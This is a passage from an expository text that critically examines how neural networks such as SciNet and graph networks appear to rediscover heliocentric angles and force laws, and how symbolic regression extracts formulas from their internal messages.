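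$$\phi_M = \theta_M + \arcsin\!\left(\frac{R_E}{R_M}\,\sin(\theta_M-\theta_S)\right).$$

In week 16, $\theta_M - \theta_S$ is −272.7°, whose sine is 0.999. Multiplying by $R_E/R_M = 0.656$ and taking the arcsine gives a correction of 41.0°. Adding this to 17.7° gives 58.7°, as in the table.

So the encoder had to learn a correction of at most 41° that depends on the angle between Mars and the Sun. The correction contains one physical constant, the ratio of the orbits' radii, which nobody gave to the network. The decoder had to learn the reverse calculation. This is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than inventing two heliocentric angles from nothing.

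### Other codes that obey the rule

Let $\phi = (\phi_E, \phi_M)$ and $\omega = (\omega_E, \omega_M)$. For any invertible 2×2 matrix $A$ and constant $c$, the code $r = A\phi + c$ changes by the constant $A\omega$ every week, so the network can set $b = A\omega$ and predict perfectly. For example, the sum of the two angles changes by 10.6° a week, and Mars's angle minus Earth's changes by −3.2°. The rule therefore doesn't distinguish the separate angles from such a mixture, and we can't work out the length of either planet's year from $b$ unless we already know $A$.

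This agrees with the plots, which showed mixtures. In their appendix summary, Iten and colleagues describe the latents as holding $\phi_E$ and $\phi_M$, which is a stronger claim than they make in the main text. The training loss also included the KL penalty. The penalty didn't separate the two angles, though one might have expected it to, because they are close to statistically independent over seventy years.

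Some nonlinear codes obey the rule as well. Consider

$$C = \omega_M\phi_E - \omega_E\phi_M ,$$

where the angles keep growing past 360° instead of starting again at zero. Each week $C$ changes by $\omega_M\omega_E - \omega_E\omega_M = 0$. We can therefore add a small multiple of $\sin C$ to either latent without disturbing its weekly increment, and the decoder can still recover both angles.

Two further assumptions rule out every code of this kind. One is continuity over a full turn. When Earth completes a circle and Mars is back where it was, the sky looks the same, so we could require the latents to vary continuously and to differ after a full turn only by a fixed amount. The code then has the form

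$$r(\phi) = L\phi + s(\phi),$$

where $L$ is a matrix and $s$ is continuous and repeats exactly after a full turn of either planet. The update rule requires $s$ to change by the same amount every week. But $s$ is bounded, so that amount must be zero.

The other assumption is that the periods are incommensurable, meaning that no whole-number relation links the two planets' years and the week. The weekly pairs of angles then come arbitrarily close to every possible pair. Since $s$ is continuous and has the same value at every weekly pair, it must be constant, and only the linear codes remain. A Martian year lasts about 1.88 Earth years, but if it lasted exactly two, this argument would fail, because $2\phi_M - \phi_E$ would never change and we could add its sine to a latent.

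The experiment didn't enforce continuity over a full turn. Earth covers only 345° in 50 weeks, so no training sequence followed the latents all the way round, and the loss didn't compare their values before and after a turn. Iten and colleagues could exclude the nonlinear codes only by looking at the plots. Training probably favoured linear codes because the encoder and decoder can approximate them more easily, but this is a guess, and the network's structure doesn't guarantee a linear code.

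### Elliptical orbits would change the answer

Real planets move in ellipses and go faster when they are nearer the Sun. Mars's heliocentric angle advances by about 4.4° a week when Mars is closest to the Sun and 3.1° when it is farthest away. Earth's rate varies much less, between about 6.7° and 7.1° a week. The heliocentric angles would therefore break the update rule on real orbits, as $\theta_M$ does in the simulation, though less severely.

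A network could still satisfy the rule by storing a different quantity, such as the mean anomaly, which is the angle a planet would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it had always moved at its average rate. The mean anomaly grows uniformly, and for a fixed orbit it determines where the planet is. For Mars it differs from the true angle by up to about 11°, several times the error that SciNet achieved on circles. A network with the additive rule and accurate predictions would have to store something like the mean anomalies rather than exactly the heliocentric angles. The rule selects quantities that advance uniformly, as the heliocentric angles did in this experiment because the simulated orbits were circles.

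Some systems may have no code that obeys such a simple rule. Iten and colleagues suggest trying update rules in order of increasing complexity until the predictions become accurate. They also point to related networks, based on Koopman operator theory, that look for variables that evolve approximately linearly. A rule that multiplies the latents by a fixed matrix would allow the sine and cosine of an angle, since a steady rotation is such a multiplication. The simpler rule of adding a constant excludes them, because a sine can't keep growing.

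In *Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets*, Zhang, Liu and Tu (2022) used more realistic orbits and imposed no update rule. They took starting positions and velocities from a NASA ephemeris, computed the orbits from Newton's laws and converted them to coordinates centred on Earth. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one input to the next, predicted each position from the ten before it. Adding the Sun's position to the input cut the mean squared error for Mars from $3.3\times10^{-5}$ to $2.1\times10^{-7}$, in normalised units. Adding Jupiter's position instead made the predictions worse, so extra inputs alone don't explain the improvement.

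Zhang and colleagues take this as a hint that the solar system is heliocentric, but it is a fairly weak one. In coordinates centred on Earth, subtracting the Sun's position from Mars's gives Mars's position relative to the Sun, so with the extra input the network could compute the heliocentric orbit in a single subtraction. The experiment shows that this input is useful for prediction, but not that the network performs the subtraction, and the network has no small layer where we could check.

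### Letting the network learn the update

The additive rule was the experimenters' choice, so an obvious test is to remove it. Li and colleagues did this with the neural differential equations mentioned earlier. They kept the same simulated observations and the same task of predicting 50 weeks from the first week's angles, but replaced the constant step with

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h),$$

where $h$ stands for the latents and $f$ is a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units. A numerical solver follows the equation forward from the encoder's output, and the decoder reads the result at each week.

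Two latents gave a much lower loss than one, and three or four lowered it only slightly further, so the paper uses two. This slight gain may come from the wrap-around problem that also affected the qubits. Two angles that both wrap around form the surface of a ring, which fits into three dimensions without a tear but not into two. At the 10th, 25th and 40th weeks, the two latents were again linear combinations of $\phi_E$ and $\phi_M$, and the learned $f$ gave two constant rates. The latents differed from exact linear combinations by a relative error of about 3%, and the learned rates differed from the expected constants by about 10%.

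The structure of this network does not explain the result. Suppose that $h = F(\phi)$ for any smooth, invertible $F$. Then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F'(\phi)\,\omega ,$$

and since $h$ determines $\phi$, the right-hand side is a function of $h$. Every such code therefore has an equation of the permitted form. Even the two sky angles have one, because the formula for $\dot\theta_M$ depends only on $\phi_M - \phi_E$, which we can work out from $\theta_M - \theta_S$. An encoder and decoder that copied their inputs would predict perfectly if $f$ learned that formula.

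Training nevertheless arrived at constant rates. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment gave that something other than the experimenters' rule favours the heliocentric angles, at least on these data. The preference could arise because a small network can easily represent a constant, or because errors in a more complicated $f$ accumulate as the solver runs through 50 weeks. Li and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. A different network size or training procedure might give a different code, since nothing in the design prevents it.

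### How much of the discovery lay in the constraint

In *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, a commentary published alongside the SciNet paper in 2020, Krenn was impressed that the network switched to a heliocentric view "without explicitly being told to do so". It's true that nobody supplied the angles or the formula for them, but Iten and colleagues did require latents that advance by equal steps, and on their simulated data that requirement nearly determines the answer. They acknowledge this, writing that SciNet uses heliocentric angles "when forced to find a representation" with very simple time evolution, and they describe a good parametrisation as something the physicist chooses.

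Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis were much harsher in Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019). They objected that the network extracts two numbers without representing that anything revolves around anything else, and that humans then identify the numbers as angles measured from the Sun. They also objected to the data. Mars's real orbit is tilted by 1.8° to Earth's, so the planet moves north and south in the sky as well as east and west, and Copernicus needed 48 epicycles (small circles whose centres travel on larger ones) to account for astronomers' observations.

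The objection about interpretation is right, and we can make it more precise. Since $\theta_S = \phi_E + 180°$, we can rewrite the line from Earth to Mars as

$$R_M(\cos\phi_M, \sin\phi_M) + R_E(\cos\theta_S, \sin\theta_S).$$

This also describes a system with Earth at the centre. A point travels around Earth on a circle of radius $R_M$ at 3.7° a week, and Mars travels around that point on an epicycle of radius $R_E$ at 6.9° a week. Ptolemy's geocentric astronomy used the same construction, with refinements. Both systems have the same two uniformly advancing angles, apart from a half-turn offset, and predict the same positions in the sky, so the latents don't establish whether the Sun or the Earth is at the centre. Calling them "heliocentric" is the experimenters' interpretation.

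The complaint about the simplified data matters less for whether the method works, because a toy problem with a known answer is a sensible first test. But it is a serious objection to the comparison with Copernicus, whose observations still included the effects of the tilt and the uneven speeds.

Most of the discovery lay in choosing the rule and simulating a solar system that satisfies it exactly. Uniform motion was a natural choice, and astronomers had looked for it since antiquity. The network found, from examples alone, a change of variables that satisfies the rule, including the ratio of the two orbits. That would be useful to a physicist who correctly suspects that a system has a simple description but doesn't know the variables.

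## Graph-network messages that matched force vectors

Like SciNet's update rule for the planets, a graph network can combine what several bodies contribute to another body's motion only by adding the contributions. Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated particles and found that contributions with few components were usually close to linear transformations of the forces. They also gave an argument for why this should happen, but their training did not meet all of the argument's premises. Even where the argument applies, the contributions need not be forces in the usual sense.

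### From pairs of bodies to an acceleration

The graph has one node per body and a connection from every body to every other. Each node carries a vector $v_i$ with the body's position, velocity, charge and mass. The network predicts the acceleration of body $i$ in three steps:

1. The message function $\phi^e$ takes the receiving body $i$ and a sending body $j$, and outputs a message, $e_{ij} = \phi^e(v_i, v_j)$.
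2. The network adds up the messages from all the senders, component by component, to get $\bar e_i = \sum_j e_{ij}$.
3. The node function $\phi^v$ takes the receiver and the summed message, and outputs the predicted acceleration, $\hat a_i = \phi^v(v_i, \bar e_i)$.

Both functions are ordinary neural networks with two hidden layers of 300 units. The model applies the same $\phi^e$ to every pair of bodies and the same $\phi^v$ to every body. Training reduces the mean absolute difference between predicted and simulated accelerations, and the training data contain no forces.

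Each step has a counterpart in Newtonian mechanics:

| Graph network | Newtonian mechanics |
|---|---|
| Message from $j$ to $i$ | Force that $j$ exerts on $i$ |
| Sum of the messages at $i$ | Net force on $i$ |
| Node function | Division of the net force by the mass of $i$ |

Nothing in the network enforces this correspondence. Training can give the two functions any form, and a message can have 100 components, whereas a force has two or three.

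The sum $\bar e_i$ is still a bottleneck for information about the other bodies, but not for the receiver's own state, which the node function gets directly. One simulation, of springs with drag, divides the drag on each body equally among that body's pairs. A network need not reproduce this division, because the node function can compute all the drag from the receiver's velocity. The messages might therefore contain no drag, even in a network that predicts it perfectly.

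### Why a sum favours linear codes

Suppose that two bodies pull a third in the same direction, and that each message is the square of the force. Pulls of 3 and 4 give messages of 9 and 16, which add up to 25. Pulls of 5 and 0 also give 25. The net force is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, but the node function receives 25 in both and must return the same output. A squared latent would have worked in SciNet because the decoder could take the square root, but here the network adds the messages before the node function can undo the squaring.

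Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, turned this into a general argument, which they called non-rigorous, and the 2020 paper repeats it. Assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, and ignore the receiver's mass for now, so that the output is the net force. With a single sender,

$$f_1 = \phi^v(v_i, e_1).$$

With several senders, the forces add up, and so do the messages:

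$$\sum_k f_k = \phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_k e_k\Big).$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$\sum_k \phi^v(v_i, e_k) = \phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_k e_k\Big).$$

For a given receiver, the node function is therefore additive in the messages. A continuous additive function is linear, and networks of this type compute continuous functions, so there is a matrix $A(v_i)$ with $f_k = A(v_i)\,e_k$. If messages have as many components as forces, the matrix is square. It is also invertible, since otherwise the network could not produce forces in every direction. Then

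$$e_k = A(v_i)^{-1} f_k ,$$

and the message is the force after some combination of rotation, stretching and shearing.

The sum therefore rules out curved codes, which a narrow layer alone allowed for the particle at constant speed. It still allows linear mixtures, so a single message component isn't necessarily the force along the $x$-axis.

### A fixed number of bodies

The simulations in the 2020 paper had four or eight bodies. In a four-body simulation, every receiver has exactly three senders, so the single-sender case that the argument starts from never occurs.

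This matters little for messages with as many components as the force. If we change one sender and leave the others alone, the change in the net force can depend only on the change in that sender's message. The same reasoning then leads to a linear relation, except that a constant can now remain. For example, the message could be $f_k + b$, with a node function that subtracts $3b$ from every sum. This gives the correct net force for four bodies but is wrong by $b$ for five. The formulas that Cranmer and colleagues expected to find in the messages allow for such a constant.

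Longer messages allow much more. Take a receiver at the origin and two bodies of unit mass to its right, at distances $x_1$ and $x_2$, which attract it with forces $1/x_1^2$ and $1/x_2^2$. Let each message be the pair $(x, x^2)$. The sums are $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $q = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and a little algebra shows that the net force is

$$\frac{4q}{(s^2 - q)^2}.$$

For bodies at distances 1 and 3, $s = 4$ and $q = 10$. The formula gives $40/36 \approx 1.11$, which matches the true force, $1 + 1/9$. A network using this formula could predict perfectly without any message containing a force. But if we add a third body at distance 2, $s = 6$ and $q = 14$, and the formula gives 0.12, while the true force is 1.36.

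In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues described this sort of shortcut as a way for the network to "cheat", and they tested for it. They trained networks with various message lengths on four or six bodies that attract each other by an inverse-square law in three dimensions, then changed the number of bodies. With messages of more than three components, the loss grew sharply as they added bodies. Networks whose messages had two or three components did better. We'd expect this if the longer messages carried descriptions of the senders and the node function worked out the forces, though we can't tell from the loss what the messages contained.

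### Approximate predictions

The argument also assumes exact predictions, which no trained network makes. Errors would matter little if they were small everywhere, because Hyers proved in 1941 that a function that is additive to within a fixed error for all inputs stays within that error of an exactly additive function. But training controls only the average error over the configurations in the data, so a network can depart far from a linear code where the accelerations are extreme without raising its average error much.

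Inverse-square forces become enormous when two particles nearly collide, so they produce many extreme accelerations. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a paper on software for fitting formulas to parts of a network, repeated the experiment with four particles in two dimensions. The accelerations had a standard deviation of about 238 for charged particles and 7.5 for springs. The networks with two-component messages had mean absolute errors of 19.1 for charged particles and 0.16 for springs.

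Near-collisions also affect the measurement of the messages, because $R^2$ depends on squared deviations and a few huge forces can dominate it. For this reason, SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a guide to the reproduction, fits the messages to the forces twice, once with all the data and once without the worst 10% of outliers.

### Forces or accelerations?

The matrix $A(v_i)$ can be different for every receiver. Once we account for mass, it can most obviously vary with the receiver's mass.

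Suppose the receiver has mass 2 and sits at the origin, with a body of mass 3 at $(1, 0)$ and one of mass 4 at $(0, 2)$. With the gravitational constant set to 1, the forces on the receiver are $(6, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. If the messages are the forces, their sum is $(6, 2)$, and the node function divides by 2 to get an acceleration of $(3, 1)$. But the messages could also be the forces already divided by 2, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their sum is then $(3, 1)$, and the node function returns it unchanged. Tan and colleagues point out that the two schemes are mathematically equivalent.

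The networks seem to have used the second scheme for gravity. For a force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r$, where $m_1$ is the receiver's mass and $m_2$ the sender's, Cranmer and colleagues fitted this formula to one message component:

$$\frac{4.59\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x}{r^2}.$$

It contains the sender's mass but not the receiver's, although the search for a formula had both masses available. The message is therefore a contribution to the acceleration, up to a linear mixture. (The 2019 paper printed a similar formula, but the search there had only the sender's mass to work with, so the absence of $m_1$ proves nothing.)

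Such messages don't obey Newton's third law. In the example above, the body of mass 3 sends a message of size 3 to the body of mass 2 and would receive one of size 2. The two sizes match, at 6, only after we multiply each message by its receiver's mass.

For springs, the fitted formula contains no mass. In these simulations the spring force doesn't depend on mass but the acceleration does, so the message is the force, and the node function must divide it by the mass. The same design therefore produced accelerations for gravity and forces for springs, and in both cases the message omits the receiver's mass. Perhaps training leads to this because the message function then has one fewer variable to learn, but nobody seems to have tested that.

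In *Graph Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning*, Li and Kim replaced the message function with a small network whose formula can be read directly. For gravity, the receiver's mass was again missing. They suggested another explanation, that their network could not multiply enough variables together. It could multiply only four, but the message function of Cranmer and colleagues had no such limit and omitted the same mass. The equivalence of the two schemes explains both results, so neither network had failed.

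It also matters for the evidence that the messages are forces. That evidence consists mainly of linear fits between message components and what the 2020 paper calls the true force components. The paper lists gravity with both masses but doesn't define the "true force" used in the fits. We can work out which definition is consistent with the results. If a message component is $u$ and the force component is $m_1 u$, and the mass $m_1$ is independent of $u$, which averages zero, then a linear fit has

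$$R^2 = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[m_1])^2}{\mathbb{E}[m_1^2]} .$$

The simulations drew masses from a log-normal distribution for which this ratio is $e/e^2 \approx 0.37$, but the two- and three-component messages scored between 0.993 and 1.000 for gravity. So unless the printed formulas are atypical, the gravity fits must have used a target without the receiver's mass. The 2019 paper gives its true force for the $1/r$ law as $m_2\hat r / r$, which is an acceleration. For springs, however, the same calculation suggests that the target was the force itself.

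None of this makes the result wrong, because the attraction per unit of receiver mass is the gravitational field, which is as legitimate a physical quantity as the force. But the network's structure didn't determine which of the two it would learn, and the fits could succeed only if their target matched the one it had learned.

### Four kinds of message compared

Cranmer and colleagues trained four variants of the network:

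- **Standard:** messages with 100 components and no restriction.
- **Bottleneck:** messages with as many components as the space has dimensions, two or three.
- **L1:** 100 components, with an added cost of 0.01 times the absolute size of the message, which pushes most components toward zero.
- **KL:** 100 components, random and penalised in the same way as SciNet's latents.

To compare messages with forces, they picked the two or three message components that varied most (for the KL variant, those with the largest KL divergence) and fitted each as a linear combination of the true force components. The table gives the $R^2$ of this fit, with the prediction loss on new simulations in brackets. The losses are comparable only within a row, because the accelerations differ in size from row to row.

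| Force and dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 (49) | 0.947 (50) | 0.004 (52) | 0.185 (60) |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 (1.2) | 0.980 (0.99) | 0.002 (0.94) | 0.425 (4.2) |
| $1/r$, 2D | 0.000 (0.077) | 1.000 (0.069) | 1.000 (0.079) | 0.796 (3.5) |
| $1/r$, 3D | 0.000 (0.051) | 1.000 (0.050) | 1.000 (0.055) | 0.332 (3.5) |
| $1/r^2$, 2D | 0.004 (1.6) | 0.993 (1.6) | 0.990 (1.2) | 0.770 (9.3) |
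| $1/r^2$, 3D | 0.002 (4.0) | 0.994 (3.6) | 0.977 (3.4) | 0.214 (9.8) |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 (0.047) | 1.000 (0.046) | 1.000 (0.045) | 0.883 (1.7) |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 (0.11) | 0.995 (0.11) | 1.000 (0.090) | 0.214 (3.8) |

The standard networks predict about as well as the bottleneck networks, but their main message components have almost no linear relation to the forces. We therefore can't tell from prediction accuracy whether the messages are forces. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, writes that the "physically intuitive workings" of graph networks make them more interpretable than other designs. In these experiments, the three physical-looking steps did not make the messages match the forces unless the messages were also short.

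Standard messages may still contain the force despite their low scores. The fit predicts activations from the force, the reverse of what a probe does, and it uses only the two or three most variable of the 100 components. It therefore tests whether those components hold the force and little else. A probe on all 100 might recover the force quite well.

The bottleneck networks score at least 0.947 in every row. The linearity argument alone does not predict scores this high, because under it the matrix could differ for each receiver, while the fit uses one matrix for all of them. A score near 1 means that the trained network uses nearly the same code for every receiver, which its structure did not require.

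The KL networks did worst at prediction, with losses up to 70 times those of the bottleneck networks. Every message contains random noise, and the noise from all the senders accumulates in the sum. Cranmer and colleagues also gave the penalty a weight of 1, while SciNet's pendulum experiment used 0.001, though the weights aren't directly comparable because the two prediction errors are on different scales. A smaller weight might have given better predictions and perhaps cleaner messages.

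### The charged particles

The L1 networks have $R^2$ values close to those of the bottleneck networks for gravity and springs, but not for charged particles, where their $R^2$ is 0.004 in two dimensions and 0.002 in three, even lower than for the standard networks. They still predicted the charged particles about as well as the bottleneck networks did. The losses were 52 for L1 and 50 for the bottleneck in two dimensions, and 0.94 and 0.99 in three, where L1 had the lowest loss of all four variants.

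The table in Cranmer and colleagues' paper doesn't support their statement that the L1 model showed the highest correlations with the true forces. L1 beat the bottleneck model in only one row, springs in three dimensions, by 1.000 to 0.995. It tied in three rows and lost in four, including both rows for charges, where it failed completely. They are correct that L1 predicted best in most cases, since it had the lowest loss of the four variants, or tied for it, on nine of the twelve data sets. Those twelve include the systems in the table plus springs with drag and a force that switches off at short range.

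The penalty may have failed here because it was too weak. Training minimises the prediction error plus 0.01 times the message size, so reducing the message size matters little when the error is about 50, as for charges in two dimensions, and much more when it is 0.045, as for springs. Li and Kim found that the outcome depended heavily on the weight given to message size, which they set to 1.0 in most of their experiments. At 0.01, a run with the $1/r$ force produced messages that were not sparse and formulas with too many terms. At 10, a run with the $1/r^2$ force reduced every message to zero.

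But a weak penalty can't be the whole explanation. In three dimensions, the L1 messages matched inverse-square gravity with an $R^2$ of 0.977, even though the error for gravity was 3.4, larger than the 0.94 for charges. The two forces depend on distance in the same way, but the force on a charged particle also depends on its own charge, which was $+1$ or $-1$ in these simulations.

This permits a code that would predict perfectly and still score zero. Let each message be the electric field of the sender,

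$$e = \frac{q_2\, \hat r}{r^2},$$

where $q_2$ is the sender's charge, and let the node function multiply the sum by the receiver's charge $q_1$ and divide by its mass. For every positive receiver, the message equals the force. For every negative receiver, it is *minus* the force. A single linear fit over all receivers averages the two relations, and the $R^2$ comes out near zero. The L1 penalty wouldn't discourage this, since the field and the force have the same size when every charge is 1 or −1.

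Fitting positive and negative receivers separately would be an easy way to check for this code. If the L1 messages were fields, both fits would have an $R^2$ close to 1. If both stayed near zero, the messages would have to contain something else, such as descriptions of the senders, which are possible when the number of bodies is fixed.

The reproduction by Tan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the field explanation. Their L1 network again predicted charges about as well as the bottleneck, with errors of 18.1 and 19.1. Their formula search recovered the form of the force law from only one of the L1 network's two main message components, and that formula covered only one direction in space. If the messages had been fields, the search should have found the simpler formula for a field in both components. Still, this was a different training run, and the 2020 networks may have learned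 something else.

Tan and colleagues also tried a fifth variant, which starts with 100 components and switches off the least variable ones during training until only two are left. Both remaining components yielded the form of the force law for charges, though one again covered a single direction. The formula contained the charges of both particles, so these messages held the force and not the field. They present the method as a bottleneck that doesn't require knowing the dimension in advance, but they also say pruning continues until the messages match the dimension of the system, so something must still determine when it stops.

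The bottleneck and the pruned network both strictly limit the number of message components, and both yielded the force for charges. The L1 penalty discourages extra components but doesn't prevent a network from using them. A strict limit keeps the network from passing long descriptions of the senders, but it allows the electric field as readily as the force, since both have two components in two dimensions. The bottleneck's scores of 0.947 and 0.980 for charges are therefore experimental results about particular trained networks, and another network with the same structure could predict equally well and score close to zero.

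## Turning the messages into formulas by symbolic regression

Cranmer and colleagues could compare the messages with the forces because they had written the force law into the simulator. This comparison is impossible when the law is unknown, so they also looked for the law in the messages alone. They used symbolic regression, which searches algebraic formulas for a short one that fits the recorded values. Researchers use the term symbolic distillation for training a network and then fitting formulas to its parts.

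### From a trained network to a formula

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training data and record what goes into the message function and what comes out. Cranmer and colleagues recorded 5,000 pairs of bodies for each search and used the message component that varied most.
2. Replace the positions of the two bodies with the displacements $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ and the distance $r$. The masses and charges of both bodies stay as they are.
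3. Search for formulas that turn these inputs into the recorded message. The search program, Eureqa, changes and recombines formulas at random and keeps the fitter ones. It returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity.
4. Choose one formula from that list.
5. Do the same for the node function, put the formulas in place of the two networks, and refit the constants to the original data.

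The last step refits the formula's constants to the data. Before refitting, the constants contain two errors, because the network approximates the data and the formula approximates the network. The form of the equation still comes from the network.

Step 2 builds some physics into the search. A formula written in displacements and distances can't depend on the two bodies' absolute positions, and the search doesn't have to derive distance from coordinates to express an inverse-square law.

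### Two small searches instead of one large one

Symbolic regression has been around for decades, and one might ask why it needs a neural network at all. Cranmer and colleagues answer with an example. Suppose that a number $z$ depends on 100 measurements $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$, each consisting of five numbers, in this way:

$$z = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(x_j)\Big).$$

The data contain only $x_j$ and $z$, so we can't check a guess for $g$ without also guessing $f$. If $f$ and $g$ each have a billion candidate formulas, a direct search has to consider $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ pairs.

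Now train a network with the same shape, using one small network for $g$ and another for $f$. The recorded outputs of the first give the search a target for $g$, and the recorded sums and final outputs give it a target for $f$. The two searches together cover $2 \times 10^9$ formulas. At a million formulas per second, that takes about 33 minutes, while $10^{18}$ would take some 32,000 years. (Eureqa doesn't try every formula, but the space it has to explore grows in the same way.)

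The saving depends on the network being divided the same way as the law. A graph network sums messages over pairs of bodies, as Newtonian mechanics sums forces, so the recorded messages can have a short formula. If the number of bodies is fixed, the messages can instead be long descriptions of the senders. Symbolic regression can still be run on those messages, but the result won't lead to the force law.

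Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on the simulation data, without a network. For six bodies under an inverse-square force, one of its formulas for the horizontal acceleration of body 2 was

$$\ddot x_2 = \frac{0.426}{367y_4 - 1470} + \frac{2.88\times10^5\, x_1}{2.08\times10^3\, y_4 + 446y_4^2} - 5.98\times10^{-5}x_6 - 109x_1 .$$

It contains no masses and no distances, and the position of body 2 doesn't appear in it either.

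### Choosing one formula from the list

A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so the smallest error is a poor criterion. Cranmer and colleagues score each formula by how much it reduces the logarithm of the error, compared with the next simpler formula on the list, per unit of added complexity:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\log(\text{error}) - \log(\text{previous error})}{\text{complexity} - \text{previous complexity}} .$$

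Complexity is the number of operators, constants and variables in the formula, with each power, exponential, logarithm and if-then condition counted three times. Taking the logarithm of the error gives halving a large error the same weight as halving a small one.

They printed the full list for one network, which had two-component messages and had learned a force that falls off as $1/r$. The correct message for this law is a mixture of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, multiplied by the sender's mass $m_2$ and divided by $r^2$. (One factor of $r$ turns the displacement into a direction, and the other is the law itself.) The scores in the last column follow from the printed errors:

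| Complexity | Formula for the message component | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $-34.8\,\Delta x/r^2$ | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | $-15.6\,m_2\Delta x/r^2$ | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | $(\Delta y - 15.6\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| 18 | as above, minus 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
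| 20 | $(4.58\,m_2\Delta y - \Delta x - 15.2\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2 - 0.227$ | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The error falls from 2.48 at complexity 14 to 0.466 at complexity 16, a factor of 5.3. The natural logarithm of 5.3 is 1.67, and dividing by the two added units of complexity gives 0.84, the highest score on the list. The highest-scoring formula is the correct law. The more complex formulas reduce the error slightly further, probably by fitting the network's small deviations from that law.

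The choice is much less clear for the inverse-square force. The highest score calculated from the printed errors is 0.44, for $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$ at complexity 12. The next highest is 0.42, for $(6.07 + 19.9\,m_2\Delta x - 154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ at complexity 20. Both formulas have the right dependence on mass and distance. The first omits the smaller displacement term and has almost nine times the error of the second, but the second contains a spurious constant. Their order would have been reversed if the step up to the first formula had added five units of complexity instead of four. The rule is therefore a useful heuristic, but someone who didn't know the law would benefit from checking the whole list.

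Tan and colleagues ran into a different problem with the same rule when they fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the rule selected

$$x_0x_1 + \frac{x_1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0} ,$$

although plain $x_0x_1$ was also on the list. They read the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. It could also be a fit to a handful of wrong answers, since it's hard to see why a language model's mistakes would follow the sine of a three-digit number.

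### How often the search succeeded

Cranmer and colleagues compared the four kinds of network by repeating the search under fixed settings with PySR, an open-source program that works much like Eureqa. A search succeeded if its formula had the form of the simulated law. The right-hand column of the table comes from the repetition by Tan and colleagues, who judged two message components for each of four force laws.

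| Network | Data sets with the law recovered (2020) | Components with the law recovered (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Pruned | not tested | 8 of 8 |

The two failures of the L1 networks in 2020 were the charged particles, whose messages had also failed the linear fit.

One failed formula came from a standard network trained on the $1/r$ force in three dimensions:

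$$\frac{0.041 + m_2\,\mathrm{IF}(\Delta z > 0,\; 0.021,\; 0.067)}{r} .$$

Here $\mathrm{IF}$ returns the first number when the condition holds and the second otherwise. The formula contains the sender's mass and decreases with distance, but it captures direction only as whether the sender is above or below the receiver.

The successful formulas contain more evidence than a tick in a table suggests. For springs in two dimensions, the formula that the search returned can be arranged by direction as

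$$\Big(0.60 - \frac{0.60}{r}\Big)\Delta x + \Big(1.36 - \frac{1.37}{r}\Big)\Delta y - 0.0025 .$$

A spring with a natural length of 1 exerts a force proportional to $(1 - 1/r)$ times the displacement, so the two constants in each bracket have to be equal. The search fitted them separately, and they agree to within 1%. Their ratio is the natural length, which the arbitrary linear mixing of the message components doesn't change. The spring's stiffness, however, can't be separated from the mixing constants without also examining the node function. Similarly, the search found the correct threshold for a force that acts only beyond a distance of 2.

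The standard networks did better in 2026 than in 2020, when they succeeded in 0 of 8 cases. Some of the 2026 successes were partial. For springs, both components gave the right dependence on distance, but only in the $y$ direction. Still, a network's leading message components can evidently encode a recognisable force law without a constraint that forces them to. The bottleneck makes this reliable. It was the only one of the four original designs that succeeded every time in both experiments.

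The KL totals agree better than the individual results. In 2020 the KL networks yielded the $1/r$ law but not the $1/r^2$ law, and in 2026 they yielded $1/r^2$ but not $1/r$. The 2020 paper also prints a failed formula, found with Eureqa, for a KL network trained on three-dimensional springs, but its table, made with PySR, counts that case as a success. With such a loose penalty, the outcome seems to depend as much on the training run or the search program as on the force.

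### A formula for dark matter

These laws were all known beforehand, but Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict the properties of a halo from its surroundings. The quantity to predict was the overdensity, $\delta = (\rho - \bar\rho)/\bar\rho$, which compares the density of matter around the halo, $\rho$, with the average density $\bar\rho$.

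The data were the 215,854 halos in the final state of one simulated universe. The graph connected halos less than 50 distance units apart, or about 150 million light years. The network had 100 message components and was trained with the L1 penalty, after which only one component was still active. Its values had a standard deviation of about $10^{-2}$, while the other 99 stayed below $10^{-8}$. All the information the network used from a halo's neighbours therefore passed through a single sum, although the number of active components had not been set in advance.

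The hand-made formula that served as a comparison adds up the masses $M_j$ of all neighbours within 20 units and adjusts for the halo's own mass $M_i$:

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + (C_2 + C_3M_i)\sum_{r_{ij}<20} M_j .$$

Symbolic regression on the message and node functions gave

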